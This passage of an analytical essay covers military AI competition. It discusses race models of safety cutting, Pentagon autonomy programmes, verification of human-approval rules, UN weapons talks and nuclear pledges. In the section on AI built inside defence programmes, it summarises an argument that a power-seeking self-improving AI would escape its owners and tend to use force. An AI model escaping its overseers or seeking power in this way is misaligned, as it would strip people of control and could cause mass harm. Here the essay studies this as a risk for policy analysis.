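- s is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Each team's score is its capability c minus its safety level s, and the highest score wins. A team with capability 1.5 and complete safety (s = 1) scores 0.5, so it loses to a team with capability 1.2 and half the safety (s = 0.5), which scores 0.7. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain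 by changing only its own choice.

The formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity and importance of skill | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 1, µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, the danger is greater when the teams know more about their positions in the race. In the top row, suppose neither team knows whether it is ahead. If one team cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 55 per cent, but a win then carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster. Its chance of winning without a disaster falls slightly, from 50 to 49 per cent, so reducing safety isn't worth it.

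A team that knows its own capability is low has less to lose. With a capability of 0.5, it expects to be behind and chooses a safety level of only 0.25. If the other team is even weaker, this team wins, and its AI has a 75 per cent chance of causing disaster.

When each team knows its own capability and its rival's, a close race is the most dangerous. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3. If it took every precaution, the follower could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.7. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety level to 0.3, where the follower could win only by taking no precautions at all. The leader still wins, but with a 70 per cent chance of disaster. In this model, the risk is therefore greatest when intelligence reports show that a rival is close behind, which officials would normally treat as a reason to hurry.

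When enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for all teams to know every team's capability than for each to know only its own. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can undermine the trust rivals need for an agreement. Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and adding teams usually increases it. For example, if no team knows any capability, with e at 1 and µ at 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from zero to 60 per cent.

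These percentages don't forecast anything about military software. The model assumes a single race in which the winner takes everything, whereas armies field hundreds of systems and can survive being second with most of them. But armies do face the same temptation to cut precautions when finishing sooner brings a reward. The Department of War's AI strategy of January 2026 offers such rewards. It directs officials to rank many AI projects by "speed and impact", and to have the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, which would leave little time to compare a model with experienced officers in realistic crises. It also sets up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute, and it lists test and evaluation among the areas where officials must remove "blockers".

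### AI built inside defence programmes

In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger expect an arms race between states to become a race to build the first self-improving AI, and then a contest between the AIs. They argue that a defence project could still get ahead of the companies that lead the research. An AI that seeks power against its owners' wishes has to escape from them while it improves itself, but its owners will help it if they also want power over their rivals. Armed forces have rarely paid for basic science, but they have sometimes taken up promising research and greatly accelerated it, as they did with nuclear weapons and rockets in the 1940s.

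In their view, such an AI would be dangerous even if its makers meant well. It would be better at violence than at negotiation, so it would tend to solve problems by force. It might also never get round to its peaceful aims, because there would always be another possible enemy to prepare for. They compare it with the Soviet Union, which promised workers a better life but spent a large share of its resources on arms.

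A story by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem applies the argument from speed to budgets. Each superpower builds a strategic computer and has to keep enlarging it. A parliament that stops to debate the funding gives the other side the lead, so parliaments lose their say over the spending.

Turchin and Denkenberger also think a state losing the race might strike first, perhaps at its rival's computing centres, chip factories or scientists. They name Russia and, to a lesser extent, China as states that might expect to lose everything if an enemy finished first. This is a problem for those who justify racing by the decisive edge it would bring, because a more decisive edge gives the rival a stronger motive to attack before it is gained.

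The argument relies on analogies and assumes an AI that improves itself to superhuman level, so it has little bearing on a swarm of drones. In 2026 the Pentagon was buying commercial models rather than building its own. But Turchin and Denkenberger did foresee that governments might seize civilian research once its military value was clear, and Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic was a step towards that.

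### Whether this is an arms race

Scharre accepts that military competition in AI is dangerous but rejects the term "arms race". He follows the political scientist Michael Wallace, who defines an arms race as abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more rivals. Normal growth is 4 to 5 per cent a year, and in an arms race it is above 10. Bloomberg Government counted about $5 billion of AI research in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, or roughly 0.7 per cent of the total. AI is also a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. In a later interview, summarised by Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 per cent and called the rivalry between the United States and China an "adoption competition", in which the organisation best able to use the technology will win.

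American spending plans have since grown. Newsinfo's *В США затеяли перестройку военных сил*, a Russian news report, states that the Pentagon has set aside $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare, but it cites no document for the figure. That would be about 11 times the 2020 estimate, though the two sums cover different things. The money depends on a budget bill that had apparently reached a dead end by December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

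Spending is a poor measure of how much armed forces delegate to machines, because replacing an "approve" button with a countdown costs almost nothing. Scharre therefore also uses "arms race" in its biological sense, in which a predator and its prey may each evolve to run faster without either gaining on the other. He thinks armed forces could enter a similar race for speed and end up with less control and no lasting advantage.

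He also objects to the term on practical grounds. Officials who believe they are in a race may skip tests, and their talk of a race may persuade a rival to do the same. He therefore advises governments not to use the term. Hegseth's strategy uses it and also states that military AI "is going to be a race for the foreseeable future".

### American plans and deliveries

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, or AUTOWARCOM, which would be the first new American command since Space Command in 2019. He explained that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (Military Times, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026). He was referring to how slowly the Pentagon buys equipment, not how slowly officers decide. A force can redesign its drones every month and still have a person choose each target, so this reason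 for the command doesn't support removing that person.

Project Agincourt, led by Owen West of the Defense Innovation Unit and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL, is preparing the way for the command. It will bring soldiers, engineers and companies together and move money and buying decisions closer to front-line units. It will test systems in realistic exercises and, "when possible", in combat. Testing in combat can shift some of the harm from accidents onto civilians, which leads the force to underestimate the harm of hasty fielding. West and Strasiser wrote in an open letter that "urgency does not excuse imprecision", according to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). But they chose to measure success by how fast a battlefield problem gets a working solution.

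The command is due by October 2027 but "remains a concept", according to the National Law Review. The president can create it without a new law, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and the budget powers that Hegseth described may need legislation. A Senate bill would authorise a similar command, but Defense Daily reported in December that support in Congress looked tenuous. The Army intends to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems by the 2028 fiscal year. Project Meridian, a study of future warfare, is due in January 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. One of the study's three leaders is Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, which sells autonomous weapons.

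ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026) reports that in 2026 the Pentagon sent Central Command more than 1,300 one-way attack drones, over 100 unmanned vessels and more than 24,000 counter-drone systems, at a cost of $782 million. These totals don't show how many of the systems, if any, choose their own targets. Agent Network, which is also in use, only presents options to commanders, according to the Department of War. An American claim that the United States must catch up with a rival's automation is therefore not evidence that the United States has already automated the decision to attack.

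### China as seen from Washington

American officials have justified several of these efforts by pointing to China. In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles by 2026 to keep pace with China. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that officials promised humans would always be in control, while outside experts expected faster machines to push people into supervisory roles. A Lawfare article that disputes the race framing recounts Vice President JD Vance's warning that if America paused AI development for safety, its people could end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI.

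Statements like these show what American leaders fear, but none identifies a decision to use force that China has handed to software. The unclassified text of Hegseth's January strategy names no rival country and says the United States already leads its adversaries. By that account, the American programme aims to keep a lead, which is a weaker reason for taking risks than a rival's existing advantage would be.

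The public record on China's side consists largely of writings. Scharre traces the idea of a battlefield "singularity" partly to a 2016 article by Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College. A forecast that combat will become too fast for the human mind can be a plan or a warning. Specialists from both countries have since called for guardrails on military AI, including its use with nuclear weapons, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Some Chinese experts evidently worry about losing control too, but their appeals don't show what the PLA has fielded or what it would do in a crisis.

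Chinese theorists borrowed so much from American projects that an American who cites their writings as proof that China will automate may be citing a reaction to earlier American plans. A Chinese officer could just as easily cite Hegseth's strategy or the new command as proof that the United States will automate. In the stag hunt, each such reading lowers that side's estimate of q, the chance that the other side will hold back. Both estimates could fall below one half before either side had delegated anything.

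### Russia and Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best available test of whether an enemy's programme forces the choice, because both sides have had years to adapt and a great deal to lose. The war has certainly forced both to use drones. Drones now fly roughly 80 per cent of each side's strike missions, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, and in October 2025 Russia sent about 5,300 Shahed-type drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles against Ukrainian cities. But these figures don't measure autonomy, and CSIS adds that today's unmanned systems still rely on a continuous link to a human operator, and that most become useless if jamming or distance cuts it.

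Reports of exceptions, such as Russia's V2U and the drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia, come mainly from people with a stake in the matter. Ukraine has an interest in portraying Russian weapons as reckless, though the wreckage and recovered code from Zaporizhzhia are much stronger evidence than a speech. A Ukrainian developer who claims that his country's drones have attacked by themselves may gain customers from the claim. Governments can also have a motive to describe a system as more closely supervised than it is.

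If these accounts are right, Russia has used drones that select their own targets since early 2025, yet Ukraine's new interceptors still rely on an operator to select theirs. This counts against the idea that a country must hand over such decisions to machines once a rival does. But Ukraine may have kept its operators because its software wasn't good enough to replace them, and jammed links give it a reason to keep improving that software. A harder test will come when the software can tell an attack drone from a friendly aircraft as reliably as an operator can.

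## Whether limits can hold

Once software can tell an attack drone from a friendly aircraft as well as a human operator can, a government that still wants operators to decide whether to fire could promise to keep them in that role and ask its rival to promise the same. Each side may believe that breaking the promise would save time in a fight. Whether the promise holds depends on how much time a breach would actually save and whether the other side would notice it.

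The repeated game in the previous section shows that limits are harder to sustain when delegation takes longer to notice. Each side valued a round at a fraction d of the round before. With those payoffs, if Red needs m rounds to notice that Blue has delegated, restraint is worthwhile for Blue only when dᵐ is at least one half. For a delay of ten rounds, d has to be at least about 0.93, so Blue has to value each round almost as much as the one before. If Red would never notice, no value of d below 1 is high enough.

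### What an inspector could see

Arms control treaties have mostly limited things that inspectors can count, such as missile silos, which take months to build and can be photographed by satellite. A rule that a person must approve each strike is harder to verify because it governs a software setting, which can be changed quickly and isn't visible to a satellite.

Suppose two drones have the same airframe, camera, processor and model, but one waits for an operator's approval before it attacks and the other doesn't. An inspector who takes both apart learns only that each could attack by itself. The inspector could find the difference by reading the settings, if the owner allowed it, but a technician could change them back within minutes of the inspection. The same is true of command software, which has no airframe to inspect.

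Surprise visits don't solve this. Suppose Blue breaks the rule on one day in ten, and inspectors arrive on 12 random days a year. If Blue couldn't react to a visit, they would have about a 72 per cent chance of catching a violation at least once (1 − 0.9¹²). But Blue can restore the setting while the inspectors are still at the gate, so their real chance is close to zero.

Deployed hardware can sometimes prove that human approval of strikes is impossible. A drone without an antenna, like the one that apparently hit Zaporizhzhia, can't receive an approval in flight. If a base has 500 attack drones but desks for only two operators, they can't approve every strike in a mass attack. But an antenna or a room full of desks shows only that people could approve the strikes, not that they do.

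A rival can learn a little more by timing how quickly weapons fire in exercises. If a battery fires 0.3 seconds after a target appears, nobody approved the shot, but a six-second gap could mean either that an officer approved it or that a programmer added a delay. A force could also practise with approvals and drop them in wartime, although fighting in a way its crews had never rehearsed would be risky.

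The most detailed evidence is in the logs, which a government could share after an incident. Red would suspect Blue of editing them, but hashes offer a partial remedy. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file of any length, and changing a single character in the file produces a different hash. Blue could send Red the hash of each day's log at midnight, which would reveal nothing useful about the contents. If Blue handed over the log after a collision, Red could compute the hash again and check whether Blue had changed the log since sending the original hash. This method can't show that the log was complete or truthful to begin with. Blue may also refuse to share a log that Red could use to learn how to fool Blue's sensors.

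Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information doesn't always establish how far people were involved in a particular strike. Even after an attack, outsiders often can't tell whether a rule on approvals was followed, so such a rule is most likely to last where a government would keep it without being watched, for example because it expects to suffer from its own accidents.

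### The American rules

Directive 3000.09 restrains the Pentagon mainly through procedure. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before a service fields it, unless an exemption applies, such as the one for supervised missile defences. The deputy secretary can waive this review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. A war would produce many such cases, so the argument from speed is most likely to succeed as a case for a waiver. The review is also poorly suited to catching a change of settings two years after fielding, because the senior officials would learn of it only if someone in the service told them.

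In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. No revised directive appears to have been made public by late November. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or may not have published the result. The memorandum separately orders a classified annex on sensitive issues.

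Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's alert, warns that the update could "herald a major change" in policy on autonomous warfare. The memorandum only hints at what that change would be. It requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". An officer who can stop the next launch but not the current one might satisfy that definition, so the definition would allow a human on the loop. The existing directive already allows that, so the definition alone would change little.

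Another clause would matter more for whether outsiders could enforce a limit. Trump told agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's approval. A vendor therefore couldn't sell the Pentagon a model with a restriction that only the vendor could lift. The memorandum also claims that competitors use military AI with "little regard for appropriate human oversight", but names no competitor and gives no example.

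Hegseth has shortened the approval process for weapons that stop drones. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a reprint of the Pentagon's announcement, reports that officials must treat delay as an operational risk and generally finish legal reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information. An official who refuses a request must explain why in writing to a task force, which makes it tempting to agree. Hegseth then issued a corrected copy of the guidance, so some details may have changed (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The policy speeds up paperwork that takes months, rather than decisions made in seconds, and doesn't change the rules for using the weapons in operations. But a shorter review also leaves less time to discover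 that a jammer or gun reacts badly to a friendly drone.

Congress could make some of these limits harder to remove by writing them into law, because a defence secretary can rewrite a directive without Congress. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 that would put the directive's review into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Republicans on the committee accepted text that mostly came from two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons.

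The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but spells out more of what that phrase requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, end its action and take manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The United States could show those records to a rival after an accident. The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which might eventually supply the accident figures that planners now have to guess.

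The committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its draft would rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that systems work against an enemy who adapts, but this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The draft also binds nobody until both houses pass it and the president signs it.

### The Geneva talks

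Governments would have to agree on any international rules, and they disagree about whether to have them at all. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

A group of government experts spent three years on the subject and adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The report contained elements of a possible instrument but left open whether that instrument would be legally binding. The treaty's review conference in November could use the report as a starting point.

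Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama made the most ambitious joint proposal for talks on an AI weapons treaty (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair one of the conference's committees, then proposed a slower timetable (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). On 29 October, 163 countries voted at the United Nations for a resolution calling for negotiations.

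Support for a binding protocol was broad at the start of the conference, but the text got weaker over the week. The last two rows below come from *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and part of his account is based on what delegates told him about closed meetings.

| Date | Proposed mandate | Result it aimed for |
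|---|---|---|
| October, seven countries | Negotiate for 25 days in 2027 | A draft protocol in 2027 |
| 23 October, Schialer | Negotiate for 30 days over 2027 and 2028 | A draft protocol by 2028 |
| 21 November, about 2 a.m. | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | A text whose legal force was left open |
| 21 November, by 3.30 a.m. | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | A text whose content and legal force were both left open |

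Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and delegates said its team had no instructions to accept any negotiations. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that the United States and Russia both opposed a binding agreement. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also lists Israel as an opponent. An Associated Press report carried by WFTV says the leading developers of autonomous weapons want fewer constraints. That motive fits the argument from speed, but it would also fit a government that only wanted to keep its options open.

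The final mandate commits states to two years of work on an instrument. A News reports that the expert group will recommend the instrument's legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, expects the talks to clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate. But the mandate doesn't commit states to a prohibition or binding rules, and it doesn't stop anyone from fielding these weapons in the meantime, though the existing laws of war still apply.

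Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere, as they did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. That ban came from separate negotiations in which no single country had a veto. But such a treaty would bind only the countries that joined, and Russia and the United States have not joined the mine ban. A country worried about Russian software would gain no protection from promises by Austria and Panama. It might still value the treaty for other reasons, since the UN human rights office warned before the conference that weapons that target people could spread to armed groups and criminals.

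### Pledges on nuclear weapons

In Lima in November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the only decision for which the United States and China have jointly done so. Neither government can check what the other's command software would do, so their commitment is a statement of intention. It may still last between governments that expect their missiles to survive a first strike, since they have the least reason to automate a launch.

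Similarly, the American defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear orders requires positive human action. The Senate committee's draft would go further by prohibiting the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties sought such a ban in 2023.

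All of these texts concern the final decision. In a separate bill, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, but the Senate draft leaves it out. Software could therefore report an attack, estimate its size and list the targets for a reply, while a president with five minutes to respond remained formally in control. Petrov's doubts were useful in 1983 because he had some reason outside the software to distrust its warning. A rule on launch decisions doesn't guarantee a president that kind of independent evidence.

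After a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that it and China would set up a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. It is unclear how far the channel would cover clashes between armed drones. If it did, Blue could use it to explain that a swarm had malfunctioned and to hand over the logs. But if two systems respond to each other every ten seconds, and officials need 20 minutes to reach the right person and agree on a message, the systems will have responded 120 times before the message arrives. The channel could prevent a second clash, but stopping the first would require the software on at least one side to slow down by itself.

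### Limits for short decision windows

Some limits might last longer because they partly accommodate the argument from speed. If a rule already allows the fast actions a force needs most, the force gains less by breaking it.

A government that fully accepts the deadline argument but rejects the tempo argument could allow automatic fire only at munitions in flight, such as missiles, shells and attack drones. Strikes on a launcher, a headquarters or a crewed ship would still need a human decision. The force would lose little by waiting for one, since those targets usually allow minutes or longer. The limit fails when software mistakes something else for a munition, as the Patriot battery's did with the British Tornado. Drones also make the category hard to define, because a small aircraft approaching a base could be carrying a bomb, a camera or weedkiller. A commander under pressure may decide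 to count all such aircraft as munitions. Red couldn't tell from a wrecked launcher whether a person had approved the strike, so the limit depends heavily on Blue's own discipline.

Nobody can approve every strike, particularly when jamming cuts the radio link, but a commander can still limit where and for how long the software may act. Directive 3000.09 already requires something similar. A weapon should complete its engagements within a time and area that fit its commander's intentions, or else stop or seek further instructions. A simple program outside the AI model can enforce these limits by blocking the release of a weapon outside the set area or time.

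That check depends on an accurate position for the drone. If an enemy's false satellite signals shift the drone's estimated position by 3 kilometres, parallel to one side of a permitted 10-kilometre square, 30 per cent of the area it searches will lie outside the square. Time limits can also fail if an officer renews them out of habit. In the earlier example of civilian lorries, renewing a one-hour limit all day raises the chance of a false match from about 8 per cent back to 55 per cent.

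Another option is to let software initiate only actions that people can undo. It might point a radar at an approaching object, move a ship out of range or disconnect an infected computer while an officer considers whether to use force. This meets much of the tempo argument, because the force still responds at machine speed. Such actions are useless against a missile seconds from the hull, so this limit also needs the exception for munitions. The two sides may disagree about what counts as reversible. Blue can switch off a jammer, but it can't bring back a Red drone that crashed while the jammer was on. In the imaginary strait, jamming led Red to send more drones. A safer rule would allow only actions that leave the other side's equipment working.

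An exchange can move too fast for the people in charge to control, so an automatic pause uses software to return the next decision to them. Suppose Blue's software stops after three replies, as in the flash-war example, and its guns keep shooting down incoming weapons during a ten-minute pause. If Red's software only answers attacks, Blue's pause ends the exchange without any agreement, because Red's software has nothing left to answer. If Red is attacking on purpose, the pause helps Red. Red could provoke three replies with three cheap drones, then use the ten minutes to move its launchers. Blue can reduce this risk by letting a commander end the pause early and by keeping the number of replies secret, though secrecy also prevents the pause from reassuring Red beforehand.

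Rivals could also agree on signals for their machines to send each other, since the machines will often meet before their governments can talk. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their navies would use common signals between ships' crews and would not simulate attacks on each other. Similarly, a drone that has lost contact with its operator could broadcast a code that means "unarmed and drifting", and the other side's software would hold fire or wait longer before treating it as a threat.

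Such a signal is easy to fake, and it is least reliable in a crisis, when defenders most need it. Suppose 90 per cent of stray drones and half of attacking drones send it. On a quiet day, when 5 per cent of approaching drones are attackers, a drone that sends the signal has about a 3 per cent chance of being an attacker. In a crisis, when half of them are attackers, that chance is 36 per cent, and few captains would hold fire. A side caught faking the signal would lose its protection for its own stray drones. That gives each side a good reason to be honest in peacetime, but little reason on the first day of a war it has planned.
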